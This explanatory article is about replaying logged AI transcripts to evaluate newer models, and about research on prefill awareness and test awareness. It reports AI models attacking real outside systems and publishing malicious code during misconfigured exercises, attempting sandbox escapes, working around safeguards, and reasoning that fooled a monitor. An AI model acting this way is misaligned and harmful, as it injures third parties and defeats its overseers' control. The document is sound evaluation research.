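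All four incidents took place in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden data. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. The models then acted against real outside systems, in runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software, which outside parties then installed. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that the internet it was using was a simulation.

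In July, Anthropic said the models had acted on the false belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. It has since revised that account, and now thinks that Mythos 5 and an internal research model were biased towards calling the internet simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. It also says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised its target as a real company but wrongly assumed that the exercise covered it.

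### The search through 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs and relied on an AI agent to find the relevant ones. That search missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training sessions and many tests unrelated to security. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic says the wider search found the four incidents again and nothing else as severe.

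The search found all four known cases, which is some evidence that it works, but those cases were severe and may have been easier to spot than milder ones. The four incidents involved seven runs, but seven in 481 million transcripts is not a rate of misbehaviour, because about 98% of the transcripts showed no sign of internet access.

### Newer models in the old transcripts

Anthropic tested newer models in two ways: by continuing the recorded transcripts and by rebuilding the situation from scratch. For the first test, it cut three of the transcripts just before the source model took a harmful step and had nine models each generate one turn. Anthropic's chart gives approximately these shares of runs in which a model did not go ahead:

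| Transcript | Source model | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Internal research model | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17% | Just under 50% | 82% |

Mythos 5.1 held back fairly consistently, while Opus 5's result depended heavily on the transcript. As in the Claude Code test, the models that produced the transcripts are at a disadvantage when tested on their own failures. Mythos 5 did worst of the nine models on its own transcript, but on the internal research model's transcript it held back in about 38% of runs, more often than five of the others, including Opus 5.

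One turn also can't show whether restraint lasts. In another experiment, Anthropic inserted a reminder of the task's limits into Mythos 5's transcript. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder came last, but in only 40% when three turns of its own activity followed the reminder.

Good behaviour in a transcript, like bad behaviour, can be due to chance. The internal research model eventually recognised that it was attacking a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed up to ten actions from that point, the same model stopped in only 5.5% of runs, Mythos 5.1 stopped in about 14%, and Opus 5 never stopped. Anthropic doesn't know whether successive decisions are independent. If every stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, half of all runs would stop within about 120 actions. If the decisions are closely linked, a model that doesn't stop early might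 never stop.

Anthropic warns that these replays may not reliably show how likely the newer models are to behave this way, because the prefixes contain another model's actions and most of the tests sampled only one turn. Anthropic says a proper assessment would place each model in a similar environment from the start and let it act over many turns.

### The rebuilt scenario

The second test does this without a logged prefix. Anthropic used the same auditing system as in its behavioural audit of Mythos Preview, so an AI auditor simulated the surroundings. The rebuilt exercise has a realistic but simulated internet, and the only solution lies outside the permitted systems. The exercise combines behaviour from Anthropic's incidents and a separate incident at AISI.

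The scenario therefore only approximates what happened to Mythos 5. The rebuilt exercise has stated limits, whereas the original prompts did not say which systems were in scope. The auditor also tries to draw out misbehaviour, which a fixed environment would not do.

Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. It gives the number of runs as 150, apparently for each model. It also built coding tasks that a model could not finish without testing or breaking the boundary of its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain it. The results were:

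| Model | Severe harm in the security exercise | Attempted sandbox escape in the coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 caused severe harm less than half as often as Mythos 5, but Anthropic still calls their rates concerning. With 150 runs per model, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so the test can't show whether Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 differ.

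In the security exercise, most of the improvement is relative to one unusually bad model. Neither Opus 5 nor Mythos 5.1 did better than Opus 4.7, which scored 22% and had attacked a real company in four separate runs. The coding tasks show clearer progress across generations. Anthropic's caption for those tasks describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to escape, but its chart shows Sonnet 4.6 higher.

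### A belief that the replay makes true

Mythos 5's claim that it was in a simulation was false during the incident but is true in the rebuilt scenario. In every run with severe harm, the model considered the situation fake in some way. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 caused such harm only after stating that the environment was simulated. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but dismissed the people or accounts it met as bots or actors.

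This makes the newer models' harmful runs hard to interpret. A model may have noticed that messages supposedly written by people read as if a language model had written them, which was true, and concluded that its environment was simulated. Anthropic says that conclusion would then be justified and the behaviour less concerning. On the real internet, the same conclusion would be wrong, and acting on it could hurt someone.

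Because no model caused severe harm without considering the situation fake, the rate in the rebuilt scenario has two factors:

P(harm) = P(concludes it is fake) × P(harm | concludes it is fake).

In the simulation, the first factor measures how often a model is right about where it is. On the real internet, it measures how often the model is wrong. Two invented models show how far apart the results can be:

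| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a simulation fake | 60% | 90% |
| Calls the real internet fake | 60% | 4% |
| Causes harm after deciding it is fake | 50% | 50% |
| Harm in the simulation | 30% | 45% |
| Harm on the real internet | 30% | 2% |

Model B looks worse in the test because it is better at recognising simulations, but model A would cause harm 15 times as often on the real internet.

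Anthropic reports that both factors were lower for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 than for Mythos 5, but gives no figures. The fall in the second is more reassuring, because a model that holds back even when it thinks nobody can be hurt does less damage when it is wrong. The fall in the first could mean that the newer models reason more fairly about the evidence, or that they are worse at spotting flaws in the simulation.

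The problem matters less if the stated belief is only an excuse. Anthropic tested this by editing Mythos 5's original transcript and letting the model continue. When Anthropic added stronger signs of a real internet at the point where the model committed to its plan, the share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in about 45% of runs, close to the rate before the change. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached a live system on the public internet stopped its original plan, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

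The internal research model's stated belief about whether the environment was real affected its actions more than Mythos 5's did. The model stopped in every run when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the environment was real, and in none when the inserted statement was that the environment was simulated. A replay in which the environment really is simulated could therefore distort that model's results more than those of Mythos 5.

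A tester can also measure biased reasoning without relying on whether the conclusion is true. Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident in isolation to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly treated the evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions. The same comparison would work in a simulation. If the separate copies found the evidence of a real system convincing but the model in the exercise dismissed it, the model's reasoning would be biased even though it correctly concluded that the system was simulated. Anthropic did not run its detailed follow-up analyses on the rebuilt scenarios.

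The recorded transcripts have an advantage here because their tool results came from the real internet. The evidence in the prefix still indicates that the system is real, even though the replayed action affects nobody. A rebuilt scenario has to imitate that evidence, and any mistake gives a model good evidence that the scenario is fake.

AISI has since taken the editing approach further, using its own incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs of AISI's test, which deliberately allowed internet access. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic replayed the transcript from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

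In its replays, AISI gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of the work so far, edited to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. A model that believes such a summary and attacks anyway is acting wrongly given what it believes, even if the replay can't reach anyone. But Mythos 5 often concluded that the target was simulated despite the summary, so the edit only partly controlled its stated beliefs. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models behave better because of better training or because they are aware of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

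### One severe case or many ordinary ones

Random sampling would probably have missed these incidents. Anthropic found six harmful runs among 141,006, according to its July disclosure as quoted by Willison (2026). A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them. Once Anthropic had found a case, it could repeat the case, change one piece of evidence at a time and question the model at different points.

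But repeated runs of one situation are weak evidence about other situations. The 82% rate for Mythos 5 has a margin of error of about six points, which applies only to this scenario with this auditor. The real-world rate also depends on how often an agent faces an impossible task with unclear limits and a route to outside systems, which Anthropic doesn't know. The results are therefore evidence that Mythos 5 was much more willing to cause harm in this exercise than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1, but they don't show that Opus 5 would attack outsiders in 31% of misconfigured tests. Anthropic is also wary of using the scores to rank models more finely.

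Incident replay suits regression testing, the software practice of rerunning old failures to check that a fix still holds. Anthropic has added three rebuilt scenarios to its standard pre-release tests: the security exercise, the sandbox tasks, and a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. None of Anthropic's eight production models carried out that attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks did so in 38% of runs. This shows that the test can detect a model that would attack, which makes the production models' results more informative.

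A regression test becomes less useful if developers train their models on similar cases. Anthropic now trains models on deliberately impossible tasks and rewards them for accepting failure. A model could learn to recognise that kind of task without becoming more cautious elsewhere. Developers can check for this by keeping some scenarios out of training. On one such set, a version of Mythos 5 with more of this training averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), compared with 4.1 for the final Mythos 5.

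OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar use of past failures. OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model after it behaved in ways that existing tests had missed. The company based new tests on those failures and says that better results on them led to safer behaviour in real use. It also replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved, to test new safeguards rather than a newer model. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones low-severity, but it gives no counts.

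OpenAI notes that the model may not repeat its misbehaviour in a replay, because of chance and because the rebuilt environment is imperfect, which leaves the safeguards with nothing to catch. Anthropic avoided this problem by running its monitors on the original transcripts. One monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The claim that the environment is simulated is still false in this kind of test, since the recorded actions affected real systems. However, the original transcripts can't show what Mythos 5 would have done if a safeguard had stopped it. In a small number of replays that continued after a block, the model often tried to get around it.

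## Can a model tell that it did not write the earlier turns?

In most replays, the transcript presents the source model's turns as if the candidate had written them. If the candidate notices, the test may show how it treats another model's work instead of how it would continue its own. *Prefill awareness* is a model's ability to tell its own earlier output from text that someone has inserted or edited.

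Earlier research on self-recognition used finished texts. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed GPT-4 could recognise its own writing, and linked this to the model preferring that writing when judging. Later papers disagreed about the cause. According to *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026), one found that judge models favour any text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. Another found that predictability explained little when a small Llama model had to say outright whether it was the author. A model's tendency to react differently to its own text may therefore be separate from its ability to identify that text.

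The main evidence on whether models can detect inserted turns comes from *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026). Four of the same researchers had already written about the question in March. *Prefill awareness* (Africa, Souly and colleagues), the earlier work, found that the ability was shallow, varied between models and datasets, and rarely appeared in normal conversation.

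### Detection and resistance

Wang and colleagues measure *detection* and *resistance*. Detection means that the model, when asked, correctly says that inserted text is not its own. Resistance means that the model stops following the direction of the inserted text and returns to its usual behaviour, whether or not it comments on where the text came from.

A model that refuses to continue a plan to seize power may have realised that it didn't write the plan, or it may object to the plan itself. Harmful transcripts make these two explanations hard to separate, so the team used trivial choices, such as between indie games and blockbusters. They asked each model 1,527 questions in seven wordings and kept only those it answered the same way every time, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

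They then inserted text arguing for one of the two options. It went in one of three places:

- in the model's reasoning, which broke off mid-sentence for the model to continue
- at the start of its answer, as an opening of about 25 words
- in a complete earlier turn, after which the user asked for a final choice.

After the model responded, it was asked whether someone else had written any of its earlier text. It had to answer "me" or "not me" immediately, without reasoning.

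When the inserted reasoning argued against its preference, Opus 4.5 identified about 35% of the insertions as not its own and never misclassified its own text. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on insertions and on its own texts, was therefore 67.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. With the strongest prompting the team tried, it identified 95% of the insertions.

Opus 4.5 detected only 9% of the complete earlier turns that it had not written, and this is the case most like a replay. Its balanced accuracy in this case rose from about 55% to around 70% when it could reason before answering, or when the question explained how prefilling works.

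These rates may understate how often a Claude model would notice another model's text. In the main results, the tested model wrote the inserted text itself, under instructions to argue for the chosen option. When a different model reworded the text, the odds that Opus 4.5 would deny writing it rose by a factor of 4.7. That would raise a detection rate of 35% to about 70%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 also reacted strongly to the change of style, but Gemini 3 Flash did not.

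Resistance depended mainly on whether the text argued against the model's own preference, and rewording had almost no effect on it. Detection and resistance rates were barely correlated (0.08) across all models, kinds of insertion and directions of argument.

That correlation compares averages, so detection and a return to the usual answer can still be linked within one condition. For Opus 4.5 and altered reasoning, the published figures imply that the model returned to its usual answer in about 68% of the cases where it detected the alteration and 38% of those where it did not. But the model was asked about authorship after it had answered. If its answer contradicted the earlier text, it may have inferred from the contradiction that someone else wrote that text. When Opus 4.5 gave reasons for denying that it wrote a complete earlier turn, half of its explanations cited such a contradiction.

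Wang and colleagues also tested 331 questions about power-seeking and simple ethics. Opus 4.5's resistance to altered reasoning rose from 49% to 87%, while its balanced accuracy fell from 67% to 53%, close to chance. When it objected openly, it blamed a leading question or called the earlier text its own mistake. A candidate model can therefore reject bad behaviour in its history without detecting that it did not write that history. This is useful for replays, because that rejection is part of what the tester wants to measure.

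### Transcripts of serious misbehaviour

For a test closer to agent work, Wang and colleagues used 500 synthetic transcripts in which an agent does something egregious, such as stealing model weights or sabotaging research. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the transcripts, and another model checked that they looked realistic. The team cut each transcript late, just before a misaligned message, and had the tested model continue from there. They then asked the model whether it had written the previous assistant messages.

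Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of the transcripts. Those answers were all correct, but the test has no control for false positives. A control would require transcripts in which Opus 4.5 itself behaved this badly, and these are difficult to obtain. Without them, the result does not show whether the model recognises text it didn't write or denies writing any transcript that contains bad behaviour.

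Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, give some reason to suspect that models disown answers because they disapprove of them. They inserted openings into the replies of ten open-weight chat models that led to harmful answers, then asked each model whether it had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. On average, the models said they had intended the answer 25.3% of the time. When they disowned an answer, they mostly cited safety rules or said they should have refused.

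The researchers then altered the weights of six of the models to suppress refusal. Before the change, the models had claimed their natural answers as their own far more often than the prefilled ones. Afterwards this difference almost disappeared, which means that much of the apparent self-recognition had depended on the refusal mechanism.

The wording of the question also mattered. When Nguyen and colleagues asked whether anyone had tampered with the response, three Qwen models almost always said no for both natural and prefilled answers, showing little or no sign of recognition. All ten models in the study are much weaker than Opus 4.5, so their results can't show how to interpret Opus 4.5's 88%.

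A developer could run the missing control with milder misbehaviour. Anthropic has real Claude Code sessions in which two of its models took destructive actions, so it could ask each model whether it wrote the turns in its own failed sessions and in the other's. If a model denied writing its own turns as often as the other model's, its answers would reflect disapproval of the behaviour rather than recognition of who wrote the turns.

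### Ordinary coding sessions

Harmless transcripts avoid the disapproval problem and allow a proper control. Wang and colleagues had six models each attempt 50 repairs of real software bugs from the SWE-bench benchmark. They also collected harmless agent tasks and chats, in which an AI auditor played the user. They showed each model its own transcripts and those of other models, and asked who had written the assistant's turns.

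The table gives balanced accuracy on the coding sessions for four ways of asking:

| Model | Plain question | No mention of insertion | Explains first, then answers | Detailed account of prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 53.7% | 52.2% | 76.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | 54.3% | 52.7% | 78.0% | 86.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 71.0% | 77.3% | 81.3% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 42.2% | 55.0% | 58.2% |

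No wording is best for every model, and a tester who tried only one wording could rank the models in almost any order, depending on which they chose. Scores also depend on the kind of task. GPT-5.2 did poorly on coding sessions but reached 77.7% on the other agent tasks with the detailed account. With the plain question, Opus 4.5 scored 80.0% on coding sessions but exactly 50% on the other agent tasks.

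When testing a Claude model, the team left out transcripts by other Claude models, because near-identical models would be unfairly hard to tell apart. But a developer's own replay usually has a new model continue its predecessor's work, which is the case the team left out. The high scores in the table therefore apply best to outside testers who mix models from different companies.

The models also relied on clues that have little to do with authorship. GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models were more likely to claim a coding session as their own if the repair had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a successful session by Sonnet 4.5 and added, "I remember the whole thinking process."

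This *success bias* can produce a good score without self-recognition. Suppose a model solves 80% of the tasks, the other models solve 40%, and the model labels every successful session as its own and every failed one as another model's. It will be right about 80% of its own sessions and 60% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 70%. In a replay built from an old model's failures, it would label most prefixes as another model's simply because the work had gone badly.

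In the comparison of successful and failed sessions, Opus 4.6 instead answered "not me" almost regardless of who had written the transcript, including for most of its own successful sessions. A tester who showed it only transcripts it had not written would have recorded nearly perfect detection. But it did not answer this way under every wording. To score 86.3% with the detailed account, it must have correctly identified at least 73% of its own sessions.

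One clue came from the test software. The team used Inspect, AISI's program for running evaluations, to save and reload transcripts, and this added a tag containing an encoded identifier to the end of each GPT-5.2 turn. Inspect's viewer didn't show the tags, but the tested model received them as part of the text. In some cases Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence that it hadn't written the messages.

On chat transcripts, Opus 4.5's attribution rate, apparently the share it disowned, was 34% with the tags and 10% without them. On coding sessions, the rate was lower with the tags (43%) than without them (51%), but with 47 transcripts in each group, the difference is about four sessions. This problem applies to replay in general, because every tester has to store one model's transcripts and convert them into a form another model can read.

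### Models rarely mention it unless asked

The coding sessions differ in length, success and format as well as authorship. To hold the first three constant, Wang and colleagues built 2,772 items from 198 chat conversations and gave the same items to 14 models. In each item, one assistant turn was either the original or a replacement, usually written by another model. The tested model estimated the probability that this turn came from a different source than the rest.

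Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen replacement receives a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen original, so random guessing would score 0.5. GPT-4o and two smaller OpenAI models scored below 0.5, so they tended to give the originals higher suspicion scores.

In this task, the tested model has to find the turn that differs from the rest, usually in a conversation it wrote no part of. A prefix from a single source model contains no such turn. The skill could matter later in a long replay, once the candidate has added its own turns and can compare them with the old ones.

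The team also had the models continue these conversations, with no hint that anyone had changed them. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever mentioned tampering, and each did so in fewer than 1% of its continuations. The models carried on without question about as often after a replaced turn as after an original one. A tester who searches continuations for remarks such as "I didn't write that" will miss most of the cases in which a model would recognize the change if asked directly.

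A model may also react to text it did not write without identifying that text as someone else's. G. and Lindsey measured entropy, or how widely a model spreads its predictions for the next piece of text. In the open-weight models they studied, entropy was three to four times lower on the model's own text than on text from elsewhere. Llama-3.1-70B could also say when someone had prefilled its answer, but that ability used a different internal mechanism.

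If foreign text makes a model less certain of its next step, rare actions could become more common in a replay. As an illustration, suppose that a model continuing its own history would delete a file 1% of the time and otherwise ask the user. If foreign text flattened its choices as much as raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 1.5, it would delete the file about 4.5% of the time. G. and Lindsey used simple prompts and older models, and they point out that agents constantly read tool results and files they didn't write, which may change the effect.

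### How recognition could bias a replay

Let d be the share of prefixes that the candidate recognises as foreign. Let m_own be its rate of misbehaviour when it takes the history for its own, and m_foreign its rate when it doesn't. The replay measures

(1 − d) · m_own + d · m_foreign.

In live use the candidate continues its own history, so the rate should be close to m_own. The error is therefore

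d · (m_foreign − m_own).

If d is 88%, m_own is 10% and m_foreign is 1%, the replay gives a rate of about 2.1%, roughly a fifth of the true rate. If m_own and m_foreign are equal, the error is zero even when the candidate recognises every prefix, so a tester can't judge from detection rates alone how far to distrust a result.

The candidate may disown the prefix and behave better than it would after its own mistakes. Wang and colleagues give an example in which Opus 4.5, asked to continue a conversation where the assistant had boasted of fraud, stopped and said that it would not say such things. They chose that example by hand. Their rewording experiment is better evidence, and it suggests otherwise. The new style made Claude models much more likely to detect that they had not written the text, but hardly changed their resistance.

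When the system prompt warned Opus 4.5 that some of its text might be inserted and told it not to let such text steer it, detection rose by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45. Because the prompt also told the model to resist, this result doesn't show how recognition alone affects behaviour. For the transcripts of serious misbehaviour, the team doesn't report whether Opus 4.5 behaved better when it denied writing the earlier turns. It is plausible that such recognition biases how agents behave in replayed transcripts, but the evidence is weak.

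The candidate could instead imitate the source model and behave worse. There is more evidence that models follow inserted text. About half the time, Opus 4.5 accepted inserted reasoning that contradicted its own stable preference, and Mythos Preview was more likely than Opus 4.6 to continue sabotage that it had not begun. However, a model can follow inserted text without recognizing that it was inserted. In most of the cases where Opus 4.5 went along with inserted reasoning, it failed to detect the insertion.

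Imitation would pull the candidate's results towards those of the source model, so a replay would understate both improvements and regressions. None of these experiments measures how strongly a model would have followed similar text of its own, which a tester would need to know to correct for this effect.

The remaining possibility is leniency. Khullar and colleagues found that models show *self-attribution bias*, judging an action as safer or more correct when the conversation implies that they took it. In one test, models wrote patches for code that contained hidden instructions to add security flaws. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the review request came in the same conversation instead of a new one.

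The bias is strongest when the model actually wrote the action. GPT-5 separated its own correct patches from its incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.99 in a new conversation, but only 0.92 when it rated them right after the turn in which it wrote them. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same GPT-5 patches, placed in the conversation as if Sonnet had written them, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. Explicitly telling a model that it had written a patch had little effect.

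In a replay, the candidate may therefore judge the source model's mistakes more harshly than it would judge its own. It might restore or report a deleted test more readily than it would in live use, which would make it look safer than it is. Sonnet 5.5's high rate of disclosing hidden code changes may be inflated for the same reason, if it had not made those changes itself.

The evidence for the bias is good, but it comes from ratings in short, simple tasks. Khullar and colleagues didn't test whether a lenient rating leads an agent to continue the behaviour. In scenarios involving scams and fake warnings, they also saw some leniency towards actions that no tested model had written. Using earlier turns that the model didn't write therefore does not always remove the leniency.

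### The source model's missing reasoning

Modern agents often generate private reasoning before each action. In the build-fixing session, the source model's reasoning at call 12 might have included a plan to leave a failing test until it had repaired a file the test depended on. If the transcript contains only messages, tool calls and results, the candidate receives the half-finished edits without the plan. It may infer that the earlier agent overlooked the test, or that the user no longer cares about it.

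If the live product lets an agent keep its reasoning between calls, removing that reasoning makes a replay somewhat unnatural, even for the same model. Khullar and colleagues make a similar point about their own tests, which removed the reasoning before asking models for ratings. The models still favoured their own actions, so the visible actions were enough to produce the bias. The bias was sometimes weaker when the removed reasoning was longer, plausibly because more of the original context was missing.

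Pasting the reasoning into the transcript as visible text creates a different problem, because the unusual format may itself lead the model to disown the text. Most companies don't let outsiders write into a model's private reasoning, so for closed models Wang and colleagues placed it in the visible answer, after a marker that opens a block of thought. They warn that this is not equivalent to real hidden reasoning. In 97% of its explanations for disowning such text, Opus 4.5 cited the unusual structure, mainly the marker.

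The marker may not fully explain how Opus 4.5 detected the prefills. The printed examples show that its own untampered responses in this condition could contain the same marker, yet under the standard question it claimed all its untampered responses as its own. A model's explanation of how it detected a prefill can be as unreliable as its other accounts of itself.

A tester could also ask the candidate to write reasoning for the old turns. That would supply an invented plan in the candidate's own style, which might justify actions the candidate would never have chosen. Developers have better options because they control the whole system. For example, Anthropic could edit private reasoning in its replays of the Mythos 5 incident. But one model's reasoning may not suit another, and none of these studies measures how much the choice of reasoning affects an agent's behaviour.

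### Reducing and measuring the effect

The easiest remedy is to remove artefacts that distinguish stored sessions from live ones. Wang and colleagues recommend inspecting the raw requests sent to the model, because the ordinary transcript viewer hid the tags that Opus 4.5 could read. Testers should also check for other differences, such as in tool-call formats and message identifiers. Removing the tags made a clear difference only on the chats.

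Style is harder to fix. Wang and colleagues gave each model five examples of its own normal answers to imitate when it wrote the text for insertion. Detection by Opus 4.5 fell sharply:

| Where the text went | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 6% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 0% |
| Complete earlier turn | 9% | 0% |

For Sonnet 4.5, detection of altered reasoning fell from 89% to 4%. Resistance also fell in the Claude models, but by less.

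Poor imitation can backfire. In the set of 2,772 items, where one model was told to write in another's style, several tested models found the imitations slightly more suspicious than ordinary replacements. Real examples of the candidate's writing probably work better than a description of its style, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to prove it.

None of these studies applied the method to a logged agent session. A tester could have the candidate reword the old messages to the user, but would have to keep the commands and file edits unchanged because the tool results depend on them. Rewording the messages would not hide differences in how models use commands. For example, one model may search a whole project before changing anything, while another opens files one at a time.

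Same-model controls, which ask the candidate about prefixes it wrote itself, give a baseline for interpreting its answers about other models' prefixes, though they don't make those prefixes look more natural. A candidate that answers "no" when asked if it wrote a prefix, for 90% of other models' prefixes and 85% of its own, has shown very little recognition. Before release, sessions by a pre-final version, like those OpenAI used, are a reasonable substitute for the candidate's own. The prefix error that OpenAI measured in ChatGPT also includes any effect of recognition.

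To find out whether recognition changes behaviour, a tester could reword a random half of the prefixes in the candidate's style and leave the rest alone. The candidate would continue all of them, and separate copies of it would answer the question about authorship, so that the question couldn't influence the continuation or the continuation influence the answer. If rewording greatly reduced detection but left the rate of misbehaviour unchanged, recognition would probably not be distorting the replay.

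Developers will have to repeat such tests for each new model. The newest models that Wang and colleagues used in their agent experiments, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, are now several generations old. Anthropic's prefill result for Sonnet 5 concerns whether a model follows inserted text, not whether it notices the insertion.

Outsiders can no longer run the whole preference benchmark on many current models. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) reports that Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash don't accept a partly written response to continue, so testers can't insert text in the middle of their reasoning or at the start of their answers. A replay can still use complete earlier turns. Opus 4.5's detection of such turns depended most on how the question was worded. A low score from a single wording would therefore be poor evidence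 that a newer model can't tell that it didn't write them.

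## Can a model tell a replay from live use?

A model could accept every earlier turn in a transcript as its own and still notice that the session is a test. In the build-fixing session, the candidate might find nothing odd in the first 20 calls, then receive a build log with dates from the wrong month. A model can also recognize that it didn't write the earlier turns when the session is live, for example after a user switches models halfway through a job. Prefill awareness and evaluation awareness therefore need separate measurements.

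A model can recognise a replay only by something that differs from live use. In a chat, few things differ because the user's messages are real. The possible clues are gaps where the tester removed names, a date or set of product instructions that doesn't fit the conversation, the style of the earlier replies, and the results of any tools. In an agent session, tool results can make up most of what the candidate reads after the branch point, so a replay has many more places where it could differ from live use.

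### Three measures on ChatGPT conversations

Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's real ChatGPT conversations with its replays of such conversations and with a set of conventional tests. The tests included scenarios that tempt a model to deceive or cheat, as well as coding and mathematics benchmarks. Separate calls to GPT-5.2 then looked for three things:

- whether a detector, asked outright, would classify the whole transcript as ordinary use or as a test
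- whether the model's chain of thought stated that it was in a test of its alignment, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend
- whether the chain of thought contained *metagaming*, or reasoning about oversight.

The last term, metagaming, comes from tabletop games, where a player metagames by using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. OpenAI's March 2026 post defines it as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. A model can do this without deciding whether it is in a test, and it can be wrong about who is checking. The build-fixing agent is metagaming, even in a live session, if it keeps the broken test only because a hidden check might detect its removal. Such an agent might delete the test if it thought nobody was looking.

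The ranges in the last column cover six groups of conventional tests:

| Measure | Real conversations | Replays | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Stated awareness of an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The zeros for stated awareness come from capability benchmarks, where a remark about alignment testing would be out of place. In the two groups of alignment tests, the rates were 1.2% and 26.8%. A monitor also scored, from 0 to 100, how much metagaming influenced the model's decisions. The average was 0.05 for replays and 0.08 for real conversations, compared with 50.5 and 72.7 for the alignment tests.

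The detector relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the user was usually trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

These figures suggest that test awareness would hardly distort the results of a chat replay. Suppose GPT-5.2 never misbehaved in conversations that the detector labelled as tests, and misbehaved at rate m in all the others. Its overall rate would be 0.9462m in real use and 0.9488m in replay, so replay would overstate the real rate by only 0.3%. In a conventional test where the detector labelled 99.9% of conversations as tests, the measured rate would be 0.001m.

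However, the replays scored lower than real use on every measure, and chance is unlikely to explain this. The rates for stated awareness correspond to about 54 cases in 299,000 real conversations and 21 in 300,000 replays. If the true rates were equal, a difference this large would occur less than once in a thousand times. Williams and colleagues don't explain the gap. Their simulation also produced too little of some kinds of misbehaviour. If it suppressed remarks about oversight too, the replays would look more natural on these measures than they are.

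### What the comparison leaves out

OpenAI concludes in its announcement that models don't seem able to distinguish replayed conversations from real ones. That goes beyond what the experiment tested, which was GPT-5.2 continuing its own conversations. A forecast for a new model uses another model's conversations, and the paper gives only one awareness figure for that case. When GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations, it said it was being evaluated in 2.7 of every 100,000 responses, compared with 2.2 in real use. The closeness of the two rates is encouraging, but the 2.7 figure is based on about five cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 6 per 100,000.

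The detector was also a separate call that read a finished transcript. It had hindsight and a direct question to answer, but it couldn't probe its surroundings as a working agent can. A model in the middle of a task could therefore notice less or more than the detector did.

*EvalDetectBench* comes closer to testing foreign prefixes. In one experiment, six models each judged real coding sessions from all six, with about 50 sessions per pairing. The score was the share of answers, across two questions, that indicated a test. Sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 looked the least like tests to every judge, averaging 0.41, compared with 0.53 for GPT sessions and 0.60 for Gemini sessions. Scores were similar whether the judge and the source model belonged to the same family (0.498) or to different ones (0.521). How much a session looked like a test therefore depended mainly on the source model's style,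 and much less on whether that style matched the judge's.

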